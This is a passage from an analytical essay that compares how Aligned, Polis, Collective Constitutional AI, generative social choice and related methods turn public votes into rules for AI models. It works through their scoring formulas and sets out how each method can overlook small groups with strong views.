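Energize AI simplified the ratings. Community Notes gives half a point to "somewhat helpful", but Energize AI's code counts "helpful" as 1 and any other rating as 0, so a lukewarm participant has the same effect as a firm opponent. X also makes new contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other people's, whereas Aligned's scoring code doesn't take a participant's record into account.

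To pass in the notebook, a guideline needs an intercept above 0.375, at least five raters, and a "helpful" rating from at least 80% of them. These are Aligned's settings as of autumn 2023, not X's. X has kept changing its algorithm and announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

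The 80% floor brings back some of the influence of turnout that the intercept was supposed to remove. With 900 people in one camp and 100 in the other, the guideline that 70% of both camps support fails the floor whatever its intercept. The guideline with 90% support in the larger camp and 10% in the smaller passes the floor, so only the intercept can keep it out. A campaign or a small group on the platform can also block a guideline by voting against it, however popular it is with everyone else, but only if it supplies more than a fifth of the guideline's raters.

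The bar set by the intercept also moves, because μ and the raters' intercepts absorb part of the approval. In a simple case, everyone rates every guideline, all participants are equally generous and no divide exists. If $a_g$ is a guideline's approval and $\bar a$ is the average approval of all guidelines, the notebook's penalties give

$$i_g = \frac{a_g - 0.635\,\bar a}{1.15}.$$

When the average guideline has 60% approval, a guideline needs just over 81% to exceed 0.375. When the average is 80%, a guideline needs 94%. Once the average rises above about 90%, even a guideline that everyone supports will fail. A guideline can lose its place because people have proposed other popular ones, even if nobody has changed their mind about it. This could happen at any time on a list that updates continuously.

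For guidelines that pass all three tests, the notebook calculates a "consensus score". If *a* is the guideline's approval rate and *i* its intercept, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{consensus score} = 1 - (1.1 - a)(1 - i).$$

A guideline with 80% approval and an intercept of 0.4 has a consensus score of 0.82. Raising the intercept to 0.6 would increase the score to 0.88, while raising approval to 100% would increase it to 0.94. So the bridging measure helps decide which guidelines enter the constitution, but ordinary approval has more influence on their consensus score once they are in.

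### The test with 680 participants

Energize AI tested its Aligned platform with 680 people in 2023. Shaotran and colleagues report that the test produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with "93% overall support". They also say that the platform scales naturally and that participants enjoyed it and had confidence in it.

The abstract of their paper does not define "overall support", which could mean the average share of raters who called each accepted guideline helpful, the average consensus score, or the share of participants who approved of the constitution as a whole. These would be very different results, because people can like most of the guidelines and still object to the constitution because of one of them or something it leaves out.

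If 93% is an average of approval rates and the notebook's settings produced the list, the figure could not have been below 80%, because the software had already removed every guideline with lower approval. Under the same settings, the average consensus score could not have been below 81%. Most of the 93% would then result from the selection rule. The abstract also omits the number of proposals the 30 guidelines came from, which would show how hard agreement was to find. It is uncertain whether the notebook's settings did produce the list. Its saved run dates from 25 September 2023, about seven weeks before the paper, and the saved output confirms that the results reached the platform but does not list the accepted guidelines.

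Averaging the same ratings that were used to select the guidelines tends to give too high a figure, because some guidelines pass when the people who happen to rate them are unusually favourable. Konya and colleagues avoided this problem by holding a separate final vote.

Energize AI recruited at least some of its participants through Prolific, judging by an optional step in the notebook that downloads demographic data from the team's studies there. In its recruitment, the test was therefore closer to a paid survey than to the open global platform the team had in mind. Some of the grantees found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and OpenAI notes that this optimism correlated with greater support for the behaviour of AI models in general. An optimistic sample could raise approval of almost any reasonable guideline. It could also leave out the people whose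 disagreement is most important for a bridging score to include, because the software can only find divides among participants.

### When few people rate many guidelines

An open platform attracts proposals faster than it attracts ratings for each one. The notebook accepts a guideline with as few as five ratings, so one person's rating can change its approval rate by 20 percentage points. If 60% of the public would support a guideline, there is about a 34% chance that at least four of five random raters do. With 20 raters, the chance of at least 80% support falls to about 5%. A platform with hundreds of proposals and few ratings for each would let many mediocre ones past the approval floor by luck.

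The intercept is supposed to be a second safeguard, but the penalties do not shrink it more when it is based on fewer ratings. In many statistical models, a fixed penalty pulls an estimate strongly towards zero when there is little data and weakly when there is a lot. Energize AI's code multiplies the penalty by the number of ratings, so an intercept based on five ratings shrinks by the same proportion as one based on 500.

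The raters' own positions are uncertain too. The software estimates an intercept and a factor for every participant, but someone who has rated two guidelines supplies only two numbers. If that person approved of both, they may be generous, they may share the viewpoint behind the guidelines, or the guidelines may be good. When most participants have rated only a handful, the model can easily misidentify people from one camp as a cross-section of the public. The model also gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, as Goyal and colleagues point out, so a careless rating counts as much as a careful one.

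Another problem is that the fitting procedure starts a new guideline's intercept at a random number between 0 and 1. The software then improves all the estimates in small steps, and the size of each guideline's steps is proportional to its share of all the ratings. In the saved run, the software stopped after 100 steps, the minimum that the code allows. In 100 steps, an intercept based on five ratings out of 5,000 would move only about 2% of the way from its random start to its best value, if the other estimates stayed fixed. Five out of eight random starts are already above the threshold of 0.375. Whether a new guideline with few ratings passes the intercept test could therefore depend mostly on chance, and selection would then depend mostly on the approval floor. The estimate would improve over later runs, since the code can start from the previous run's values.

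### When the hidden scale misses the divide

Energize AI's notebook uses a single hidden scale, so the model can represent only one main line of disagreement. Suppose that line is political and unrelated to religion. Of 1,000 participants, 800 are secular and 200 are religious, in the same proportions in both political camps. If 95% of the secular participants and 30% of the religious ones approve of a guideline on how an assistant should discuss faith, its approval is 82% both overall and in each camp. In the simplified model with two camps, the guideline has a factor of zero and an intercept of 0.82, so it counts as one that unites people, and it passes the approval floor. A score by demographic segments would have given it 30%, provided that the organisers had asked about religion.

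Adding a second scale might reveal the religious divide, and the code has a setting for this. But each scale adds an unknown for every participant and every guideline, so a second scale requires more ratings per person than an open platform with many proposals is likely to have.

The model may also miss even the one divide it can represent. Giving participants positions on the scale incurs the factor penalty on all of their ratings, so the software does it only if the positions improve enough predictions. Suppose that everyone in two camps of equal size rates every guideline, and that each camp is the more favourable one on half of the guidelines on which they differ. With the notebook's penalties, the best solution represents the camps only if the gap in approval exceeds about 29 percentage points when they differ on every guideline, or about 62 points when they differ on one in ten. Below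 these levels, it sets every factor to zero, and the intercept depends only on total approval. Aligned would then be counting votes in the ordinary way, and its users would see no sign that bridging had stopped working.

Groups that agree with everyone else on most issues but disagree on a few are the most likely to fall below these levels. At the demonstration day, someone asked whether Aligned adjusted for minorities and culturally disadvantaged groups or went simply by numbers, and the attendee's notes record no clear answer. The notebook contains no such adjustment, and it downloads participants' demographic data only after calculating the scores.

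## The view that groups should be found from the votes themselves

Polis, like Aligned, looks for divisions in the votes instead of defining them in advance. It sorts participants into separate opinion clusters, and a statement scores well only if every cluster tends to agree with it.

Polis's designers distrust predefined categories. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe political parties as a kind of clustering across all issues at once, which often forces voters to give up positions that matter to them. An organiser who scores statements by party builds that compromise into the result. Surveys with fixed questions have a similar weakness, because the researcher decides beforehand which differences to look for. On Polis, participants write most of the statements, so a division can appear on any subject they raise, whether or not it follows age, religion or party.

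The designers' main example is a consultation on Uber that vTaiwan ran in Taiwan. Close to 2,000 people took part. Moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The participants fell into two clusters, one for Uber and one against. The clusters disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated and whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but both wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. The organisers had made sure to invite taxi drivers and Uber drivers, but the software found the divide without any data on which participants were taxi drivers and which were Uber drivers.

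### How Polis draws its map of opinion

Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to other people's. The software doesn't analyse the text, so it works in any language.

The software puts the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average of other participants' votes on it. It then applies principal components analysis, a standard way of summarising a large table, to find the two directions in which participants differ most. This produces a flat map on which people who vote alike are close together. In the Uber consultation, the first direction separated supporters from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in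 the votes. The second, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%.

Filling gaps with averages makes people who vote rarely look moderate, because most of their row consists of averages and they end up near the centre of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by

$$\sqrt{C / C_p},$$

where *C* is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person *p* has voted on. Someone who has voted on 34 of 275 statements is moved about 2.8 times as far from the centre. The correction assumes that people's missing votes would be much like the ones they have cast. But Polis tends to show divisive statements first, to place people quickly, so the first few votes can make someone look more extreme than they are. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing data "somewhat ad hoc" and say that better methods exist.

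The software then groups people who are close together on the map. It uses k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is near the centre of its own cluster. Polis tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that gives the most compact and well-separated clusters. The best number can change as votes come in, especially early on, so the software switches to a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row.

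### Multiplying the agreement rates

If $N_g$ members of cluster *g* have voted on a statement and $A_g$ of them agreed, Polis estimates the cluster's agreement rate and multiplies the rates of all clusters:

$$\text{group-informed consensus} = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 work like two imaginary votes in each cluster, one for the statement and one against. They set the rate at one half when nobody in the cluster has voted, and they have less effect as real votes accumulate. These rates do not use the averages that helped to draw the map. Passes count in $N_g$, so an unsure participant who passes lowers the score as much as an opponent does.

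Suppose that a large cluster casts 900 votes on each of two statements and a small cluster casts 50. The first statement gets 855 agree votes in the large cluster and 2 in the small one, for 90% agreement overall. Its score is (856/902) × (3/52), or about 0.05. The second has 80% agreement in both clusters and scores about 0.63. Because no rate can be higher than 1, the product cannot exceed the rate in the least supportive cluster. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, intended that even one small group united against a statement could keep it from scoring highly when all the others are unanimously in favour.

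Every cluster affects the score, whereas max-min bridging agreement uses only the lowest cluster's agreement. Because the score is a product, a given increase in agreement raises it most in the cluster that agrees least. Ignoring the imaginary votes, a statement with 90% agreement in one cluster and 10% in another scores 0.09. Ten more percentage points in the first cluster would raise the score to 0.10, while ten more in the second would double it to 0.18.

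The score also depends on the number of clusters. A statement with 80% agreement in every cluster scores 0.64 with two clusters, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. Scores from different consultations are therefore comparable only if the number of clusters is the same.

Changing the number of clusters can reverse a ranking within one consultation. Suppose statement A has 90% agreement in the first cluster and 60% in the second, while statement B has 70% and 75%. Multiplying the rates puts A ahead, 0.54 to 0.53. If the software splits the second cluster into two halves that feel the same way about both statements, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.39. B now ranks higher, although no votes have changed, because the second cluster's opinion counts twice.

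### Polis compared with the two grantees' measures

| | Max-min bridging agreement (Remesh) | Intercept (Aligned) | Group-informed consensus (Polis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the groups? | Organisers, by demographic traits | Nobody: software places people on a scale | Software, from the votes, up to a limit of five |
| Does group size count? | Not in the score | Little in the intercept, but fully in the 80% approval floor | Not in the score, but small groups may get no cluster |
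| What happens to missing votes? | Software predicts them and counts the predictions | Software ignores them | Software uses averages for the map and ignores missing votes in the score |
| What can an outsider check? | The minimum, from published segment figures; the predictions only with the votes and the model | The public code; the results only with the ratings | The public code; the score by simple arithmetic, given the votes and clusters |

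Polis takes the choice of groups away from organisers, but the groups it finds are not neutral. It uses every statement to map participants, so twenty near-identical statements on one subject carry twenty times the weight of a single one. People who write many statements can influence how participants are grouped, and so can moderators, who decide which statements are duplicates. Nobody can move the boundary between two age bands this way, although organisers can choose a boundary that suits them from the start.

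Polis's score counts only the votes that people cast, so it avoids the prediction errors that Lequeu and colleagues found in small groups. But a cluster's rate may be based on very few votes. If four people in each of two clusters have seen a new statement and all eight agree with it, it scores only (5/6)², or 0.69. A good statement that is submitted late may therefore rank below an older one with less support.

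Polis is the easiest of the three to check. According to Participedia, its creators released the software under an open-source licence in 2016, after requests from the Taiwanese government. The Computational Democracy Project maintains a public data repository and notebooks for researchers. For Remesh, Lequeu and colleagues could test only a partial version of the STUMP prediction model. Even on Polis, checking the clusters is harder than checking the multiplication, because the rule that a number must win four times in a row makes the result depend on the order in which votes arrived. The final table of votes may therefore not be enough to reproduce it.

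### Recursive Public

Polis has been tried at least twice on rules for AI. One trial was Recursive Public, the OpenAI-funded project that Chatham House and vTaiwan ran with the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. The results of one consultation were meant to set the questions for the next. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, report three groups of participants: 528 people in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan. The team recruited them through its networks, social media and newsletters, without trying to match the make-up of any population. About half of the international group worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men.

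The first consultation asked what the priorities for governing AI should be. Of 389 statements, 307 had at least 70% agreement, which the team called firm consensus, and 171 had at least 90%. The team then did a "deep dive" on the contentious question of whether an AI system's answers on matters such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with local culture or law. Only 2 of the youth group's 51 statements reached 70%, and none reached 90%. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements on the same question reached 70%, and 2 reached 90%.

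Devine and colleagues conclude that people who agree on broad questions about AI may disagree on narrower decisions. The drop in the youth group fits this, but the result from Taiwan shows that the topic alone does not explain the drop. The groups had different members and voted on different statements, so differences in wording and recruitment may explain much of the gap.

These cut-offs are plain shares of agreement, not group-informed consensus. A statement could reach 70% even if every member of a cluster with 30% of the participants rejected it. The project used Polis to collect votes and map opinion, but its headline figures do not include the protection Polis provides for smaller clusters.

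The team treated divisive statements as material for further discussion and reported them to OpenAI. One example was that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those traditions, which 144 people supported and 106 opposed. Another listed example was that ChatGPT should answer differently on women's rights depending on the country, but only 55 people agreed and 207 disagreed. Nearly four in five of those who took a side rejected it, which is closer to a consensus against the statement than to a division.

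The team also found that its open question about priorities produced less distinct clusters of people. It therefore added Talk to the City, a tool that uses a language model to extract arguments from the statements and group similar ones, whoever wrote them. One reason was to reduce the risk of obscuring minority opinions, but the published map included only statements on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer. This threshold would have excluded a view held by a third of the participants, and a view held by very few could appear only as a statement that nearly everyone rejected.

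### Collective Constitutional AI

In the other trial, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, the researchers also trained a model on the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company could not track race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted poor answers.

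The researchers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 were left after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable material. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and Polis found two clusters. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants it reports elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and kept those that scored at least 0.723. With two clusters, that score is equivalent to about 85% agreement in each, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell short. The cut-off depended on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not on a view about how much agreement a rule needs, so a longer constitution would have lowered it. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and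 the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, to make the two lists comparable in training.

The researchers left out statements on which the clusters split. Two of these were that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had written both themselves, to include potentially controversial views. The public constitution therefore gives priority to neither the common good nor individual liberty, and the researchers also left trade-offs between the accepted principles to the model. Recursive Public at least reported its disputes to the company, whereas the constitution used to train the model contains no record of this one.

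The effect on small groups was mixed. The 75 final principles include one about being understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities, so a rule that benefits a minority can pass if most other people support it. They do not include another of the researchers' opening statements, that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Huang and colleagues gave every statement equal weight, though they acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others. They also decided against a demographic analysis because of privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups, so it is unknown whether any demographic minority objected to the accepted rules.

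The list also contains principles that hardly anyone could oppose, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". They support part of the argument in *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) that Polis creates "illusions of consensus". Connor describes a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because its leader saw no connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus. He thought consensus required people to talk in person. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI did not reach that kind of consensus, since they judged isolated statements and never had to reconcile them.

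The criticism is a stronger objection to presenting such a list as the outcome of deliberation than to using it to screen out rules that one side rejects. The list also affected the model trained on it, which showed less social bias than the model trained on the company's constitution in all nine categories that the researchers tested, and did about as well in mathematics and language.

### When a small group has no cluster of its own

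Polis has a clear advantage for people who share an outlook but no demographic trait. If 60 objectors are spread evenly among 1,000 participants, for example, no score based on segments can reveal them. But Polis's score, which multiplies agreement rates across groups, protects them only if the software gives them their own cluster.

Suppose there are two clusters of 500, and all 60 are in the same one. If they reject a rule that everyone else accepts, the rule scores 0.88, well above the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI. If the 60 formed a third cluster, the rule would score 0.02 on the same votes.

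Large groups have a strong advantage when software maps participants from their votes. If everyone votes on everything, the variation a divide creates is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the number of statements on which the two sides differ, where *p* is the smaller side's share of the participants. For an even split, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and for a group of 6% it is about 0.056, so the small group must differ from everyone else on more than four times as many statements to affect the map as much as an even split does. A group that votes like its neighbours except on one matter of conscience has almost no chance of getting its own cluster.

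Even a group with many distinctive views may struggle to make them visible, because Polis shows popular statements more often. The chance that a participant sees a statement depends on the square of its overall agreement rate, among other factors. All else equal, a statement with 5% support is 256 times less likely to appear next than one with 80%. Polis partly offsets this by giving extra exposure to new statements and to those that separate people on the map. But a small group can be identified as separate only if enough people vote on the statements that few others support.

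The designers say in the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that organisers could instead define them by the answers to a few selected statements. Anyone with the votes could test stability by calculating the scores with two, three, four and five clusters and marking any statement whose rank changes a lot. This would expose results that depend on an arbitrary number of clusters, but it would not reveal a group that stays hidden at all four settings.

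Allowing many more clusters would help such groups, but it would also let a handful of people who happen to vote alike block a statement. A cluster of five that unanimously opposed a statement would limit its score to 1/7, or about 0.14, even if everyone else supported it.

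## The view that small groups with strong views need rules of their own

Polis, Aligned and the Remesh process all favour rules that people on several sides can accept. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that seeking consensus can hide real conflicts and erase minority views. The objection is strongest for rules that matter a great deal to a few people and very little to anyone else.

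Suppose 60 of 1,000 participants belong to a religious group whose members refuse blood transfusions. They propose that when a patient has refused one, an AI assistant should explain the alternatives instead of urging the patient to change their mind. For the 60, the rule could matter in a life-or-death decision. Most of the other 940 have never thought about the issue, and some dislike the proposal. It will rank low on all three platforms, even if few people oppose it, because none of the scores counts indifference as support.

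A better formula would not help, because yes and no votes don't record how strongly people feel. The count is 60 yes and 940 no whether the 60 are desperate and the 940 barely care, or the other way round.

### A rule left out and a rule imposed

The group could complain that the process left out a rule it needed, as with the proposal on transfusions, or that the process imposed a rule it rejects, such as one requiring the assistant to always press patients to accept standard treatment. The Remesh participants who opposed all restrictions on answers had the second kind of complaint.

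Bridging scores offer some protection against imposed rules, because a group with its own demographic segment or opinion cluster can hold down the score of a rule that its members reject. But every other group can do the same to the rules that this group proposes. Giving more groups this power therefore reduces the number of imposed rules while making it harder for any small group to get a rule that it needs.

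The two complaints call for different remedies, because adding one rule to the list does not remove another. A group whose rule is missing wants it added, while a group that objects to a rule wants a veto, an exemption or at least a record of its objection.

### Places in proportion to numbers

Another of OpenAI's grantees, the Generative Social Choice team, worked on the problem of missing views. It treated choosing statements like electing a committee, in which a party with 40% of the voters expects some of the seats. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has several fairness conditions for such elections, and the basic one is justified representation.

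*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies the condition to online comments. With *n* participants and *k* places on the list, a group has a claim to representation if it has at least *n*/*k* members and they all approve of the same statement. The list satisfies justified representation if, in every such group, at least one member approves of a chosen statement. Nobody has to define the groups in advance, so the condition can also cover people who share a view but no demographic trait.

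With 1,000 participants and a list of ten rules, a group needs at least 100 members to have a claim. The 60 who refuse transfusions have none, though they would have one on a list of 17 rules, because 1,000/17 is about 59. Even then, the list might not include their proposal, because a rule that everyone approves of, such as one telling the assistant to be accurate, would satisfy the condition for every group. Justified representation ensures that the list doesn't completely ignore a large group, but the group may still not get the rule it cares about most.

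The condition makes more difference when opinions are divided. Revel and colleagues tested it on ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble, from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each question, they chose the eight comments with the highest minimum approval across left-, centre- and right-leaning participants. These lists satisfied justified representation on only five of the ten, and 15% of participants approved of none of the eight comments. When the researchers enforced the condition, that share fell to 4%.

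The condition reduced bridging only slightly. Without it, the total bridging score of the eight comments was on average 1.06 times as high, compared with a theoretical maximum of eight times. For every question, one or two comments were enough to satisfy the condition, which left at least six places for the comments with the highest bridging scores. The researchers used Remesh's predicted votes and rounded each one to a yes or a no, so prediction errors could hide some people who approved of nothing on the list.

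Hafid and colleagues used the same Remesh data to compare more methods. On divisive questions, bridging gave more people a comment they approved of than ranking by number of approvals did, but usually fewer than methods based on justified representation. The difference was clearest on very short lists. However, even the most widely accepted comment chosen by those methods had less support across political groups than bridging's. Only two of the six questions counted as divisive, so the evidence for a general conclusion is limited, though the researchers found the same pattern in data from an online citizens' assembly in the UK.

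### Matching each participant to one statement

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) consider justified representation too weak. If 600 participants approve only of one party's rules and 400 only of another's, a list with nine rules from the larger party and one from the smaller satisfies justified representation, because everyone approves of something on it.

The team's stricter version, balanced justified representation, matches every participant to one statement on the list, with the same number of people per statement, apart from rounding. With ten places, each statement has 100 people. The nine rules from the larger party would have to cover 900 people, including 300 from the smaller party who reject them. Those 300 are enough for three places of their own, so the list fails. Only a list with six rules from the larger party and four from the smaller one passes.

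The full definition uses ratings instead of yes-or-no votes. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be participant *i*'s rating of statement α, and $\omega(i)$ the statement matched to that participant. A matching fails if there is a group *S*, a statement α and a rating level θ such that

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

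Such a group is large enough for a place on the list. Its members would all rate some statement at θ or higher, but each is matched to a statement they rate below θ. A list satisfies the condition if at least one balanced matching has no such group.

Fish and colleagues show why the ratings matter with an example in which two people have to fill two places, and each rates the possible statements from 0 to 3.

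| Statement | First person's rating | Second person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the first person | 3 | 0 |
| Specific to the second person | 0 | 3 |
| Compromise A | 2 | 2 |
| Compromise B | 2 | 2 |

A list of the two compromises fails the balanced condition when the full ratings are used, because each person alone makes up *n*/*k* of the participants and would give another statement a 3. Only a list of the two specific statements satisfies the condition. If a rating of 2 simply counted as a yes, the compromises would seem to represent both people perfectly. A max-min score calculated from the full ratings would also choose the compromises, because their lowest rating is 2 and each specific statement's lowest rating is 0. Fish and colleagues wanted to avoid lists of vague, inoffensive statements, which reveal little about what people think.

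Graded ratings measure how well a statement expresses someone's view, not how much that person cares about the issue. Each participant also counts as one person towards *n*/*k*, however strongly they feel. The balanced condition can therefore give a large minority a more specific statement, but it doesn't give the group of 60 a place on a list of ten.

### A list of five views on abortion

The team's process builds the list one statement at a time. In each round, it searches for a statement that *n*/*k* of the participants not yet matched to one would all rate as highly as possible. It matches those people to the statement and repeats the search with the remaining participants.

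This process satisfies the balanced condition. In any group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate some statement at θ or higher, everyone is still waiting until the process removes the first member. Until then, that statement is available, so the process will choose it or another that at least *n*/*k* people rate at θ or higher. The first member removed therefore has a statement that he or she rates at θ or higher, as the condition requires.

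A language model, GPT-4o in the current version, writes new statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this process as the only such method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. The proof of these guarantees assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. In a test, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extended the theory to imperfect answers from the model.

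In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion and used their answers to produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each. Eighty-four of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

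That figure is less impressive next to the team's comparison, in which the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements and 78 people gave their own statement one of the top two ratings. For both lists, the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, in the way that gave the highest average, which helped both results. Better evidence for the team's process comes from a search for groups whose members all rated one statement from the other list at or above a given level and their own statement below it. The largest such group had five people for the team's list and nine for GPT-4o's, and it would take 20 to violate the condition. The search covered only the ten statements on the two lists, so some other statement could still produce a violation.

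### Letting people say how much they care

The Inclusive.AI team used its voting tokens to record how strongly people felt. Its paper, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), discusses weighted and quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, one vote for a proposal takes one token, two take four and three take nine. Someone with 100 tokens could cast ten votes on one rule or one vote on each of 100 rules. The 60 who refuse transfusions could cast 600 votes for their proposal, enough to outweigh 500 mild opponents who use one token each. According to OpenAI, the team found that people saw voting as fairer and more democratic when it showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

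OpenAI later collected ratings of how strongly people held their views. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants saw up to 20 requests a user might make to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the assistant should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also add their own criteria, which only they rated.

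These ratings can distinguish cases that look the same in a yes-or-no vote. If two people rate a criterion at +10 and 14 rate it at −1, its average is about +0.4, although most of them are against it. But an average can hide a conflict. If eight people give +10 and eight give −10, the average is zero, the same as if nobody cared.

Hitzig and colleagues also let the number of raters affect the score. When an answer meets a criterion, it earns

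$$\text{average rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of raters}},$$

before the researchers add up the criteria and divide by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rate at an average of 5 is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 is worth just as much. This gives a person with an unusual concern far more influence than any bridging score would, but it also gives the same influence to someone with a whim.

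The researchers published the data in two forms. The full set contains about 15,000 criteria, including ones that contradict each other. The core set contains up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One request is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion says the assistant should include relevant Islamic context, and another says it should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core set includes neither, and its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

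In a second survey, the two sets predicted the crowd's average ranking of new answers almost equally well, and both put about three quarters of the pairs of answers in the right order. That is a good result for anyone who wants a short summary of what most people prefer. But it does little to reassure a small group, because the core set could omit that group's favourite criterion and still predict the average almost as well.

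### Two uses of the same survey

OpenAI had already used this survey to revise its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) focuses on "preferences that were shared across the crowd". The company had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the existing Model Spec, then looked for where participants disagreed with the model. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

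To find possible changes, a researcher read the participants' views and a reasoning model searched them for patterns. Both then checked proposals against the whole crowd's views. Staff reviewed the results and considered risks the survey could not measure, such as mass manipulation. A preference held by only a small group, however strongly, had little chance of becoming a proposal. OpenAI said that disagreement among participants showed "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", and left it to future research.

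The CoVal data preserve much of what this process left out, including conflicting criteria and the strength of each person's views. But Hitzig and colleagues present the data mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis. A small group can therefore find its objections in a public dataset even if no rule in the Model Spec addresses them. The dataset could serve both research and rule-making if the company used it as a source of proposals for later revisions. Publishing the ratings alone would show that a group's views had lost out, but it would not change the rules.

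### Recording disagreement in the rules themselves

*Living constitutions* suggests keeping unresolved disagreements in the document that guides the model. The proposal gives every provision one of three labels:

- A provision is settled if discussion ends without any material objection. Commitments based on human rights are settled from the start.
- A provision is contested if people still disagree in good faith after an informed discussion. The document then contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note on who proposed each and why.
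- A provision is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave the question open, for example because the law differs between the countries where people use the model.

Opponents who want a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement persists after people have learned about the issue, that it is shared by a constituency and not just held by individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The same body drafts all the versions because the minority's text might otherwise be worse written than the majority's.

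This approach would partly help a group with either complaint. If the process has imposed a rule on the group, the group's alternative has the same formal standing as the main text and is ready for the next revision. If the process has left out the group's proposal, that proposal could survive as a minority version of a related provision. But the approach does not specify what a model must do with a contested provision. The model might present several positions, follow the main version unless a particular setting calls for another, or refer the matter to a person. If it always follows the main version, the group's view is recorded but does not change the model's behavior.

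*Living constitutions* requires a disagreement to belong to a constituency and follow social position, which could also exclude some small groups. Sixty members of one religion could probably meet that test, but sixty people who share a conviction and are scattered across every age group, religion and party might not. The test could then miss them for the same reason that a score by demographic segments does.

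A committee also needs time to hear every claim. In the paper's simulation, 1,000 citizens send proposals and claims of disagreement to a committee that can handle 20 items per round. Even when everyone was honest, an average of 465 items were waiting after 100 rounds, and the committee had upheld only 82% of the genuine claims. When some citizens flooded it with false claims, it upheld an average of 46% of the genuine ones across the levels of bad faith tested, mostly because genuine claims got stuck in the queue. The numbers depend on the assumed capacity, but they show how a procedure for protecting minorities can fail them if it is too easy to use.

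### One default, exaggerated feelings and harmful demands

Defenders of bridging can answer that a list of opinions is different from a set of rules. Five statements about abortion can describe what Americans think even though they contradict one another, but an assistant can't follow all five when a user hasn't said which view they prefer. It needs a default, and one that several sides accept is easier to justify than one that a single group demands.

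That is a good answer when rules conflict, but many small groups want rules that don't. The proposal on transfusions, for example, applies only when a patient has refused one, so it changes nothing for people who want standard treatment. A company could adopt many such conditional rules alongside its general ones. OpenAI also raises the possibility of several defaults that reflect different perspectives and value systems. This would make the choice of any single default less important, though someone would still have to decide which users get which one.

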